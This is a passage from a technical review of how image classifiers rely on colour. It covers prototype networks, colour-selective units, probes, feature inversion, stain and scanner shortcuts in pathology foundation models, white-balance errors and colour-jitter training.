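Without its colour branch, LucidPPN loses 1.4 points of accuracy on birds and flowers, 0.4 on dogs and none on cars. This fits the two-cue model, since cars of the same type come in many colours. The greyscale branch correctly identified 80.1 per cent of birds, whereas the pretrained network tested by Singh and colleagues classified only 31.0 per cent correctly in grey photographs. Grey photographs therefore contain enough information to recognise most species, and much of the pretrained network's loss of accuracy probably came from what it had learned. However, the two networks differ in design, and LucidPPN's bird photographs were cropped.

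The 1.4 points added by the colour branch may understate how much colour helps in classifying birds. The single-branch network scored 6.5 points more than the greyscale branch. It can use patterns such as a yellow stripe on a dark wing, whereas LucidPPN's colour branch processes only one blurred colour at a time.

In another test, the researchers rotated the hues of the bird photographs by random angles and then rescaled each pixel to restore its brightness. This addresses the objection that recolouring also changes brightness.

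| Network | Original hues | Random hues | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% | 0.63 |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% | 0.88 |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% | 1.00 |

The greyscale branch kept its accuracy because the recoloured images look almost identical to the originals in grey. This confirms that recolouring barely changed brightness, so PIP-Net's drop in accuracy comes from the wrong colours. Neither PIP-Net nor LucidPPN was trained with colour augmentations, so adding them might reduce the difference between the two models.

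Two further examples show that a network can depend on colour for particular classes even when colour hardly matters on average. The Lamborghini Aventadors in the car collection are typically red. When Pach and colleagues turned them green or yellow, the single-branch network often mistook them for the Gallardo, which is typically green in the collection, or the Diablo, which is usually yellow. It made this error on 24 altered images that LucidPPN classified correctly, while LucidPPN erred on 3 that the single-branch network got right. For cardinals turned yellow or indigo, the corresponding numbers were 34 and 1. The cars are a clear case of a colour shortcut, because a green Aventador is still an Aventador, but it is more debatable whether an indigo bird should still count as a cardinal.

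### Whether people understand the explanations better

Ninety people took part in the first user study, 30 for each type of explanation. They saw the evidence for a network's two most probable bird species, without numerical scores, and had to say which one it had predicted. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time with PIP-Net, 67.9 per cent with LucidPPN and 69.9 per cent with the single-branch network. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference between LucidPPN and PIP-Net was just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Since the single-branch network did as well as LucidPPN, the researchers attribute most of the improvement to the aligned parts, not to the separation of colour.

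In a second study, 40 people rated how much colour had influenced LucidPPN's predictions. The researchers counted colour as important if LucidPPN was right but its greyscale branch was wrong, and as unimportant if both were right. People who saw the grey patches and colour samples without scores were right 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Those who also saw the scores for each branch were right 60.9 per cent of the time, so they still often misjudged the role of colour.

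### Testing an existing model or building a new one

Altering images works with a model already in use, but the result depends on how well the alteration isolates one property. Nauta and colleagues used a standard hue shift, which also changes luminance, and they note that smoothing texture can slightly alter shape. Burgert and colleagues used two measures of texture and two of shape to find settings for their alterations that suppressed one property and mostly preserved the other. The brightness correction from the LucidPPN experiment would be a simple way to improve the hue scores.

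LucidPPN avoids most of these problems because its greyscale branch receives no hue. The separation is incomplete, since both branches receive brightness. A white bird, for example, differs from a black one in both the greyscale and colour copies. Giving the colour branch only hue removes this overlap. With that change, the network kept most of the benefit of colour for birds but only about a third of it for flowers, where telling white petals from yellow ones, for example, may depend on more than hue.

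The greater limitation is that LucidPPN's explanations apply only to LucidPPN. The single-branch network confused recoloured Lamborghinis and LucidPPN mostly did not, so examining LucidPPN would not have revealed the other network's shortcut. A grower who wants to know whether an existing strawberry classifier relies on red has to test it on altered images. Someone choosing a new classifier could use one with separate colour and shape branches, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

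### Recent prototype networks and transformers

Elhadri and colleagues credit LucidPPN with clarifying the role of colour but point out that it still mixes shape and texture. Pach and colleagues name separating the two as future work. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a different approach, YoursProtoP, which splits a PIP-Net prototype covering several visual concepts into one prototype per concept. This could give red feet and red beaks their own prototypes, but it could not separate a foot's colour from its shape.

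Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, tested whether prototypes alone make a network rely less on surface appearance, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the object that matched the texture in 55.1 per cent of cases, and a version with prototypes did so in 62.8 per cent. Adding a training penalty on features that reveal blur, noise or colour changes lowered this to 29.7 per cent. Answers that matched the shape rose only from 19.1 per cent for the ordinary network to 29.8 per cent for the one with the penalty, about 40 per cent of whose answers matched neither object. The test does not isolate colour, but it shows that a network with readable prototypes can depend on a shortcut as much as an ordinary one.

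Prototype networks based on transformers exist, but none appears to separate colour from shape as LucidPPN does. The closest work on transformers, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), altered photographs by keeping the outlines and filling each region with a random texture or colour. For many models, a simple classifier trained on internal features from natural photographs could still separate objects from their background in the altered ones. Most models trained for object recognition did substantially worse on the altered images, but still better than a guess based on position alone.

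## Colour inside the network: units, probes and reconstructions

LucidPPN separates colour from shape by design, but most networks mix the two. To find where these networks store colour information, researchers have measured how single units respond to colour, trained simple classifiers to read colours from activations, and reconstructed images from activations. None of these methods is enough to show that a network uses colour, because its activations can contain information that doesn't affect its predictions.

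### Colour-selective units

A unit is one channel of a layer, and its activation measures how strongly part of an image contains the pattern that the unit detects. To test whether colour belongs to that pattern, a tester collects the image patches that activate the unit most, converts them to grey and measures the activations again. If w is the activation for a patch in colour and w′ the activation for its grey version, the colour selectivity index is

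α = 1 − Σw′ / Σw

where the sums run over all the chosen patches. Suppose three patches of strawberry skin produce activations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in colour and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in grey. The sums are 2.7 and 0.6, so the index is 0.78. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) uses this formula, which it credits to Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell. It treats units above 0.25 as highly colour-selective and units below 0.1 as practically colour-blind.

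A small positive index is weak evidence that a unit responds to colour, because the tester picks the patches that activate the unit most, and almost any change to them will tend to lower the activation. A unit that detects outlines may also respond less to grey patches because some edges have faded. Measuring the effect of another mild alteration, such as a slight blur, would give a baseline.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, calculated the index differently. They averaged up to 100 of the patches that activated a unit most, giving more weight to stronger activations. They then found the direction **v** in colour space along which the pixels of this average patch varied most, and measured its angle from the axis **b**, which runs from black to white:

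α = (1/90°) × arccos(**b** · **v** / (‖**b**‖ ‖**v**‖))

The index is 0 if the average patch varies only in brightness and 1 if it varies only in colour. This version describes the colours of a unit's preferred patches but does not test the unit on grey ones. A unit that detects strawberry seeds could have a red average patch, and so a high index, even if it responded just as strongly to grey seeds. A unit that responds to any vivid colour could have a greyish average patch and a low index.

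Rafegas and colleagues applied this index to VGG-M, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. About 40 per cent of the units in the first layer were colour-selective, 30 per cent in the second and around 20 per cent in the deeper layers. The layers grow from 96 to 512 units, so the number of colour-selective units still rises from about 38 to about 100. One unit in the fourth layer responded to red mushrooms. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) also found in *Color Representation in CNNs* that deeper layers strongly entangle colour with shape, for example in units that respond to object parts in particular colours.

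VGG-M's top-1 error, the share of images for which its most probable class is wrong, rose from 27.5 to 51.1 per cent when a subset of ImageNet images was converted to grey. Its relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the grey images divided by accuracy on the originals, was therefore 0.67. This shows that the network depends on colour, but it doesn't show that the colour-selective units cause that dependence.

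Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *Color for object recognition*, found that in three convolutional networks, images that activated colour-sensitive units were more likely to be misclassified when their colours changed. This correlation does not show that these units caused the errors, because many of the images may show objects with a typical colour, which the networks could also detect through other units.

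### Selective units in newer networks

Training affects how many units respond to colour. *Planckian Jitter* reports far fewer colour-sensitive units in networks trained with standard colour jitter. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, found a slightly lower share of these units in CLIP than is usual for object-recognition networks. They suggest that learning to read text in images may have turned some colour units into pattern units.

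Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, compared a ResNet-18, several vision transformers (ViTs) trained with labels or hashtags, and DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on images without labels. He measured how the features that each network passes on to other tasks responded to coloured MNIST digits and their grey originals. He counted a unit as colour-selective if its total response to the grey digits was less than a quarter of its response to the coloured ones. On average, about 26 per cent of ViT units were selective, compared with 10 per cent of DINOv2 units and 1.4 per cent of ResNet-18 units.

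These shares cannot be compared with those for VGG-M because the index and the images differ. The cut-off is also much stricter than in *Planckian Jitter*, where a unit counts as highly selective if it loses more than a quarter of its response. The table shows how much the cut-off matters. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that Bianco trained on each network's features to name car colours from 15 options.

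| Network | Units that lose over 75% of their response in grey | Units that lose at least 10% | Accuracy on car colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.4% | 65.0% | 54.6% |
| ViT-B | 15.5% | 67.6% | 71.9% |
| ViT-L | 20.2% | 68.7% | 78.8% |
| DINOv2-S | 8.9% | 44.0% | 51.8% |
| DINOv2-B | 10.2% | 56.9% | 46.1% |
| DINOv2-L | 12.1% | 60.4% | 41.6% |
| DINOv2-g | 9.0% | 52.2% | 42.0% |

ResNet-18 seems to have almost no colour units with the strict cut-off, but with the looser one it has nearly as many as ViT-B and more than any version of DINOv2. Some of the differences may also come from brightness, since the grey digits were brighter than the coloured ones.

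Bianco concludes that the share of selective units clearly correlates with performance on colour tasks. The ViTs fit this pattern, but ResNet-18 has the smallest share of selective units and still does better on car colours than every version of DINOv2. A moderate response to colour in many units may be as informative as a strong response in a few.

Bianco also improved the DINOv2 results without retraining the networks. He replaced the values of the non-selective units with their square roots, keeping the signs, and trained new classifiers on the result. Average accuracy on car colours rose from 45.4 to 58.6 per cent. The features must therefore already have contained colour information that the first classifiers did not use.

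### Reading typical colours from grey images

A simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, like those used to find concept activation vectors, is called a probe.

Chen and colleagues used probes to test whether networks represent an object's typical colour in greyscale images. They collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, up to five of each, and assigned each kind one of ten typical colours. They converted the photographs to greyscale, equalised the brightness values and passed them through five networks, including CLIP and DINOv2. A separate probe for each layer predicted the typical colour.

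Each probe was tested only on kinds of object that it had not seen in training. A probe tested on bananas, for example, could not have memorised that bananas are yellow, but it might have learned from lemons and daffodils. At the best layer of each network, the probes chose the right colour for 40 to 44 per cent of the objects, compared with 14 per cent for always guessing the most common colour. With colour photographs, their accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher.

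Brightness explains only a little of this result. For four sizes of DINOv2, accuracy was between 46.2 and 51.8 per cent on ordinary grey images, and equalising the brightness lowered it by 4 to 5 points. Larger versions did better whether or not the brightness was equalised.

Chen and colleagues also tested grey copies of recoloured objects, such as the blue strawberry. Probes could hardly detect the blue, but they predicted red about as well as they did from a grey copy of the original strawberry. The prediction of red must therefore have come from the object's shape, texture or context.

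Converting an image to greyscale removes hue from the input, but the network may still compute something that stands for red when it detects a strawberry. Later layers could respond to that inferred red much as they respond to visible red. A good score on grey images therefore does not rule out a role for colour features in the answer.

The inferred colour adds no new evidence about the object, because the network derives it from what remains in the grey image. For example, the inferred colour cannot distinguish a ripe strawberry from an unripe one of the same shape and texture.

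Part of the association may also come from the probe. Leaves have similar textures, so a probe trained on several green plants could label a new plant green even if the network had represented only its leafiness. Chen and colleagues found that, in later layers of four networks, the predicted colour matched a typical colour of the object identified by a second probe in about 55 to 65 per cent of cases. This could mean that the networks link objects to colours, or that the colour probe has learned which textures go with which colours.

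### Reconstructing pictures from activations

Reconstructing an image from a network's activations can show what colour information remains at each stage. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained inverse networks, each of which turns the activations of one stage into those of the stage before. Chained together, these networks reconstruct an image.

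The researchers compared a ViT, which classifies whole images, with DETR, a transformer that locates and labels the objects in an image. They recoloured single objects and left the rest of each photograph unchanged. The recoloured objects included a green stop sign, a blue bus and a grey giraffe.

Reconstructions from DETR's first stage showed the altered colours. The colours faded in the next stage, the encoder, and by the decoder they had shifted towards the objects' typical colours. The stop sign and the bus turned red, and the grey giraffe turned yellow. Reconstructions from the ViT kept the altered colours throughout.

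The drift towards typical colours is better evidence that DETR loses the altered colour than that it stores a typical one and substitutes it. Rathjens and colleagues trained the inverse networks to minimise the average squared error, so the networks tend to produce an average of plausible pictures when information is missing. If DETR's activations represent a stop sign but not its colour, an inverse network trained on ordinary photographs will probably reconstruct it in red.

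When the researchers changed the colour of whole images, the ViT's accuracy fell, while DETR's performance stayed the same. These results agree with the reconstructions, although the networks had different tasks. The ViT chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and DETR found objects from 80 mostly broad categories. The colour information in DETR's first stage thus seems to make little difference to its final output.

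### How activations change with hue

Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, studied how a network's activations move when only the hue of an object changes. He drew simple shapes in hues from all around the colour circle and passed them through pretrained networks. Since the circle ends where it began, the activations trace a closed loop. A loop of this kind can be written as a sum of waves, of which the first two are

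**a**(h) ≈ **a**₀ + **c**₁ cos h + **s**₁ sin h + **c**₂ cos 2h + **s**₂ sin 2h

where h is the hue, **a**₀ is the average activation, and the other vectors give the directions of movement. The first wave completes one cycle as the hue goes round the circle, and the second completes two. Together, they accounted for 84 to 88 per cent of the variation with hue.

The directions were also similar for different shapes. Each pair of vectors **c** and **s** defines a plane, and the cosine of the angle between the planes for different shapes was at least 0.96 (1 means the planes are identical). Turning a red square blue therefore moves the activations within nearly the same planes as turning a red circle blue, although the size of the movement depends on the shape.

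Much of this order was present before training. On one measure, an untrained network scored 0.976 and a trained one 0.868. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that a probe could decode colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet. Orderly colour information can therefore come from the images and the architecture, so it is not evidence that the network has learned to use colour for its task.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

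Consider two strawberry classifiers that both compute one value for redness, r, and another for seed pattern, s. Their scores for "strawberry" are

Classifier A: 2s

Classifier B: 2s + 3r

For a ripe strawberry with redness r = 1 and s = 1, classifier A gives a score of 2 and classifier B gives 5. A probe can recover r equally well from either classifier. If a tester sets r to 0 and leaves s alone, A's score stays at 2 but B's falls to 2. This change shows that B uses redness and A does not, which the probe cannot show.

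Chen and colleagues found a gap of this kind in PaliGemma, a vision-language model. A probe on the layers of its language model correctly identified the typical colour of 43.2 per cent of the objects in grey photographs, but the model itself named the typical colour of only 4.1 per cent when asked directly. Another model, Molmo, had similar scores on the two tests, 42.7 and 44.5 per cent. Part of PaliGemma's failure may come from how it handles the question or phrases its answers, but the probe alone would not have revealed the difference.

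Whether a model uses colour can also depend on what else is in the picture. Arias and colleagues showed CLIP coloured shapes on coloured backgrounds and had it choose a description of the shape's colour. When neither the shape nor the background was black, white or grey, CLIP was right 83.4 per cent of the time. They then showed it colour names printed in a different colour on a white background, such as the word "green" in red letters. CLIP chose the colour the word named in 81.1 per cent of cases and the colour of the letters in only 16.7 per cent.

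### Changing a colour factor inside the network

In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) changed the colour information in a classifier's activations to test whether the classifier uses colour. They trained it on MNIST digits in random colours, so colour gave no clue to the digit, and it reached about 97 per cent accuracy. Just before the final step, it represents each image with 64 numbers.

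The researchers trained a second network, T, to translate these numbers into three groups, or factors: one for the digit, one for its colour and one for everything else. T learned from pairs of images that shared either a digit or a colour. For two red digits, for example, the colour factors should be similar and the other factors unrelated. T is invertible, so it can turn the factors back into the original 64 numbers without losing information. The test has four steps:

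1. Translate the activations of an image into factors.
2. Change the colour factor and leave the others as they are.
3. Translate the factors back into activations.
4. Run the rest of the classifier and compare its answer with the original one.

Changing the digit factor strongly affected the predicted digit, but changing the colour factor hardly did. The classifier was therefore almost colour-invariant at this layer, as expected after training on random colours.

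Esser and colleagues estimated that colour took up 11 of the classifier's 64 dimensions and the digit took up 22. In an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, colour took up 19. The estimates suggest that the classifier kept some colour information it did not use, but they are rough. Depending on how the underlying correlations are scaled, the formula used for the estimates could give about 11 dimensions even for a property the classifier had discarded.

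They also tested a ResNet-50 trained to classify animal faces. It was insensitive to a factor for greyness but sensitive to one for roundness.

The lack of an effect is convincing only if the factor represents colour. If T had put the colour information in the wrong factor, changing the supposed colour factor would also have had no effect. One control is to repeat the test on a network trained with a planted colour cue, such as the ordinary network for Coloured MNIST, where changing the colour factor should often change the answer.

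Another control compares the edited activations with those the network produces for a genuinely recoloured image. Sun did this for edits that rotate the hue. At five places in the networks, the best single rule for all hues did worse than leaving the activations unchanged. Rules fitted separately to 40-degree segments of the colour circle did between 1.55 and 15.9 times better than making no edit.

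Sun also found that a random edit could match the true hue change better than a fitted edit on a geometric measure, yet completely disrupt the network's later output. A changed answer after an internal edit is therefore weak evidence that the network uses colour, unless altering the colours of the image itself produces a similar change.

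## Colour differences between hospitals, cameras and lighting

In practice, image colours change when a laboratory stains tissue for longer than usual, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a camera corrects wrongly for the lighting. These changes are usually subtler than a channel swap or a colour inversion, but they are much more common, and some of them are correlated with the label in the training images.

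### How a hospital's tint can predict the diagnosis

To examine a tumour, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue and stains it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then digitises the slide. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) attributes differences in appearance to staining protocols, stain concentration, batch effects, tissue processing and scanners. These differences arise within laboratories as well as between them.

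Suppose Hospital A's slides look purple and Hospital B's look pink. Hospital A treats more advanced cancers, so 80 per cent of its patients relapse, compared with 20 per cent at Hospital B. A classifier trained on equal numbers of slides from both can predict relapse with 80 per cent accuracy from the tint alone, although it cannot tell apart any two patients from the same hospital. Testing it on new slides from these hospitals would not reveal the problem. The classifier's accuracy would fall to 20 per cent at a third hospital with purple slides and a relapse rate of 20 per cent.

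In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) found the conditions for this shortcut in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of slides from many hospitals. Patients' characteristics differed between hospitals for all six cancers they studied. For breast cancer, these included age, ancestry, hormone-receptor status and survival without progression.

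A convolutional network could also identify which hospital a slide came from. AUROC here is the probability that the network ranks a random slide from a given hospital above a random slide from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. The network's AUROC averaged between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical data averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the image network's performance.

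To find out whether networks use differences between hospitals' slides, the researchers had them predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours in two tests. In the usual test, slides from one hospital can appear in both the training and the test set. In the stricter test, all slides from a hospital stay in one set. Networks could predict 56 of the characteristics in the usual test, but they could not predict 20 of these in the stricter one. For ancestry in breast cancer patients, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Performance changed little for characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade.

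### What colour normalisation leaves behind

Colour normalisation adjusts slides to look as if one laboratory had prepared them all. One type of method, named after Reinhard, reduces colour variation in images of any kind. Others treat the two stains separately. They convert each channel value x to an optical density, −ln(x/255), because the densities of two overlapping stains add up:

**o** = h**v**₁ + e**v**₂

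Here **o** holds the pixel's three densities, h and e are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin, and **v**₁ and **v**₂ are the colours of the two stains on that slide. The method estimates h, e, **v**₁ and **v**₂, then replaces the two stain colours with those of a reference slide. Suppose a pixel contains one unit of haematoxylin and no eosin. If the hospital's haematoxylin has densities (0.6, 0.7, 0.3) and the reference slide's has (0.7, 0.7, 0.2), the pixel changes from (140, 127, 189) to (127, 127, 209), a slightly bluer purple.

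Howard and colleagues tried several kinds of normalisation, including two forms of greyscale. For every cancer, one of the greyscale forms made the hospital hardest to identify, but the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 with every method. Even after normalisation, texture measures differed more between hospitals than colour measures did.

Greyscale conversion can also leave some of the stain's effect in the image. When the researchers added an artificial staining change to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital, a network identified the altered slides perfectly. After greyscale normalisation its AUROC was still 0.934, presumably because the change also affected brightness.

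Normalisation did reduce the problem. Without it, 36 per cent of the predictable characteristics became undetectable in the stricter test, compared with 17.5 per cent with a stain-separating method named after Macenko. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend normalisation, but not as a substitute for testing the network on hospitals that were not in its training data.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

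Many recent pathology classifiers use a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides. The foundation model turns each small region of a slide into an embedding, and a simpler classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from these embeddings. Training on slides from many sources might make the embeddings less dependent on the hospital.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches from five cancers and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

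Robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer / neighbours from the same centre

If an average patch had 30 neighbours with the same cancer and 40 from the same centre, the index would be 0.75. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its embeddings could identify the centre with 99.3 per cent accuracy and the cancer with 83 per cent.

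The centre also affected the errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and looked at which neighbours caused the wrong answers. If the centre made no difference, 20 per cent of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest ones came from the patch's own centre.

Newer results are similar. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report an average score of 0.72 for ten models on PathoROB, a later benchmark with a different scale (Virchow2 scores 0.86 on it). Their fine-tuning method raised the average to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals clustered by scanner. Three hospitals with the same scanner shared one cluster, and the other two, which had different scanners,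 each formed a separate cluster.

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, measured how much such differences affect predictions for patients. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of eight foundation models to predict survival in bowel cancer, then tested them on 2,875 patients. Each patient had one slide from Britain and another that a Norwegian laboratory had stained and scanned on five devices. Two images of the same patient got the same prediction (good or poor outcome) about 80 per cent of the time with the least consistent model and 90 to 93 per cent of the time with the six most consistent. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the two slices of tumour, but most pairs are scans of the same slice.

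### Stain or scanner

Colour differences between hospitals have several causes, which researchers can separate by controlling how they prepare the slides. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose one tumour of each of 14 types, cut each one into neighbouring slices and sent these to 30 British hospital laboratories for staining. They scanned every slide on three devices. The measured stain colours clustered mainly by scanner and not by laboratory. Within each tumour type, embeddings from the foundation model UNI-v2 also grouped by scanner, while those from another, TITAN, hardly did. Neither model's embeddings grouped visibly by laboratory.

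This seems to conflict with the strong hospital signatures that de Jong and colleagues found. Those signatures may come largely from scanners, tissue processing and patients, which Chai and colleagues kept the same or analysed separately. But they judged the grouping by eye from two-dimensional plots, which can miss information that a trained classifier would find.

Staining may still affect accuracy. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers on slides from one hospital and tested them on slides stained at 74 institutions, all scanned on the same type of device. Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 93.9 to 84.2 per cent with UNI-v2 and from 82.1 to 46.6 per cent with an ordinary ResNet-50. However, the test slides came from different patients, and some of those cases may have been harder to diagnose.

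In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) varied the scanner, staining time and slice thickness separately. Their classifier, which predicted prostate cancer relapse, had been trained on slides made with one standard procedure.

| Test slides | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard procedure | 0.682 |
| Different scanner | 0.686 |
| Longer staining | 0.617 |
| Thinner slices | 0.605 |
| Thicker slices | 0.582 |

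Changing the scanner did not lower the scores, although the embeddings contained features that distinguished the two scanners. The lower scores for the other slides are harder to interpret, because those sets are smaller and may contain a different mix of patients. Slice thickness also affects more than colour, since a thicker slice contains more overlapping cells.

Witte and colleagues then removed the features most associated with the second scanner. Taking out 3,500 of the 3,840 features raised the average score on unfamiliar kinds of slide only from 0.609 to 0.622, and on thin slices the result remained below that of the original embeddings. Removing features that identify one kind of technical change may therefore help little with another.

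### White-balance errors in ordinary photographs

A white plate reflects yellowish light under a household lamp and bluish light in the shade. A camera's white balance estimates the colour of the light and corrects for it. If the estimate is wrong, the whole photograph has a colour cast. People tend to discard such pictures, so collections from the web contain few of them.

In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) measured how incorrect white balance affects image classifiers. They compared 1,797 correctly balanced photographs with versions of each rendered for five colours of light in two camera styles, then used the differences to simulate white balance errors in the ImageNet validation images. The accuracy of six networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, fell by an average of 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points across the ten versions. Some versions look nearly normal, so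 the loss with a strong colour cast is probably larger.

They also made a more realistic test set from 518 raw files. Raw files store what the camera's sensor recorded before any colour processing, so the same shot can be rendered with correct or incorrect white balance. AlexNet, fine-tuned on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, scored 79.2 per cent with the camera's automatic white balance and 73.4 per cent with various other settings. This drop of 5.8 points is smaller than the 13.6 points it lost when errors were simulated on CIFAR-10's own photographs. The two sets contain different pictures, however, so the difference does not prove that the simulation exaggerates the effect.

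Correcting the colour casts before classification brought AlexNet's accuracy back up to 77.2 per cent, recovering about two thirds of the loss. A simpler method, which assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey, worked poorly because cameras process colours further after white balance. The assumption itself can also be wrong. In a close-up of ripe strawberries, for example, the method would treat part of the fruit's red as a cast.

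### What changes along with colour

Comparisons between hospitals, cameras or lighting conditions test a network on real colour changes, at their natural size. An artificial hue rotation can show that a network depends on colour, but not whether colours will vary enough in use to affect its results. In the real comparisons, though, other things usually change along with colour, and how many depends on the comparison.

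| Comparison | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Slides from different hospitals | Type of cancer | Patients, tissue processing, stain, scanner, sharpness, compression |
| Neighbouring slices stained by different laboratories | Tumour, tissue processing, scanner | Stain, small differences in tissue |
| One slide on several scanners | Tissue, stain | Colour, sharpness, compression |
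| One raw photograph with different white balance | Scene, camera, sharpness | Colour, tone |

Howard and colleagues believe that staining is a main source of the hospital signatures, but they did not test compression, which another study had found to influence classifiers on the same collection. Two newer image sets show the same tissue scanned on different devices. *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 tissue regions, each captured by five scanners, and *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses 323 lung cancer specimens, each scanned on six devices. Scanners can still differ in sharpness as well as colour. To isolate colour, a tester could give an image from one scanner the colours of the matching image from another and check whether the prediction changes as it does between the two original scans.

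### Skin lesions and the case against ignoring colour

Photographs of skin contain both useful and misleading colours. *Diagnostic and Prognostic Deep Learning Applications for Histological Assessment of Cutaneous Melanoma* lists colour among the signs that physicians use to recognise melanoma, along with irregular borders, asymmetry, diameter and change over time. The colours of the lighting and of surgical ink are unrelated to the disease, but if doctors mark mainly the lesions that worry them, ink will predict melanoma in the training images. Henriksen and colleagues mention surgical markings and rulers as well-known examples of shortcuts in skin photographs.

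One response is to leave such images out. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* describes a set of 668 images that the researchers reduced to 349, partly by excluding those with hair or ink. This removes the shortcut from the data, but accuracy on clean images doesn't show how a classifier handles marked skin. Greyscale copies are also a poor test for ink, because a dark line round a mole is just as visible in grey. A better test would use photographs of the same lesion before and after marking.

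Making a classifier ignore all colour would protect it from changes in lighting, but it would also remove a sign of disease. The following invented numbers measure how blue an area looks in two clinics, where the second clinic's lighting adds 15 to everything:

| Clinic | Surrounding skin | Harmless mole | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| B | 25 | 35 | 50 |

A classifier that learned in Clinic A to call anything above 27.5 a melanoma would be wrong about every mole in Clinic B. A colour-invariant classifier would avoid this error but could not use the colour difference between moles and melanomas. Subtracting the value of the surrounding skin gives 10 for the mole and 25 for the melanoma in both clinics, which removes the effect of the lighting but keeps the difference between the two. Afifi and Brown's work shows that real colour casts are not constant shifts, so the correction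 would be less exact in practice.

Colour also carries useful information in stained tissue. A region crowded with cell nuclei is bluer because haematoxylin stains nuclei, and a method that gives every region the same average colour would hide this difference. Howard and colleagues warn that greyscale normalisation probably discards relevant biological information, and most of the medical networks that Burgert and colleagues tested lost much of their accuracy in greyscale. Henriksen and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained classifiers to give matching predictions for different scans of the same tissue. A moderate penalty for disagreement improved consistency and often accuracy, but too strong a penalty reduced accuracy even as consistency kept rising.

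A classifier for skin or tissue therefore needs two tests. The first checks that its answer stays the same when only the camera, scanner or lighting changes. The second checks that its answer can change when the colour of the lesion or tissue itself changes. The second test is needed because a network that ignored colour completely would fail it but still pass the first.

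## Training classifiers to ignore or share colour

Developers can make a classifier less sensitive to differences in camera, scanner and lighting by varying the colours of its training images, or by building the network so that it treats different hues alike. Testing the network on images with altered colours shows how much either change helped, while its accuracy on the original images shows whether it lost colour information it needed.

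### Colour jitter and random greyscale conversion

Colour jitter alters the colours of a training image at random each time the network sees it, but keeps the label. Random greyscale conversion turns a share p of the images grey. If ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, f the network, x an image and y its label, training with random greyscale minimises the average of

(1 − p) × ℓ(f(x), y) + p × ℓ(f(grey(x)), y)

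The second term is low only if the network can recognise objects without colour, but the first term does not penalise it for using colour when available. Random greyscale conversion therefore teaches a network to recognise objects without colour, but misleading colours may still cause it to misclassify colour images.

Hue jitter goes further because it gives some training images the wrong colours. If training in the berry model recolours a share of the berries red or yellow at random, colour matches the variety for only half of those berries. Once the share exceeds 22 per cent, colour is a worse cue than shape across the training set, and the best classifier relies on shape. Its accuracy on berries in their natural colours falls from 95 to 85 per cent.

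In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) measured both gains and losses from jitter. They trained networks with and without it on eight photograph collections, and averaged their accuracy over hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees. On Oxford Flowers, jitter raised this average from 13.4 to 68.4 per cent, and raised accuracy on the original images from 66.8 to 68.8 per cent.

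Colour jitter lowered accuracy on the original images in three of the eight collections, by 0.3 points on ImageNet, 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. The largest gain was 4.1 points, on Stanford Cars. A gain does not prove that colour was useless, because jitter also gives the network more varied training images, and in a small collection that benefit can outweigh the loss of colour information.

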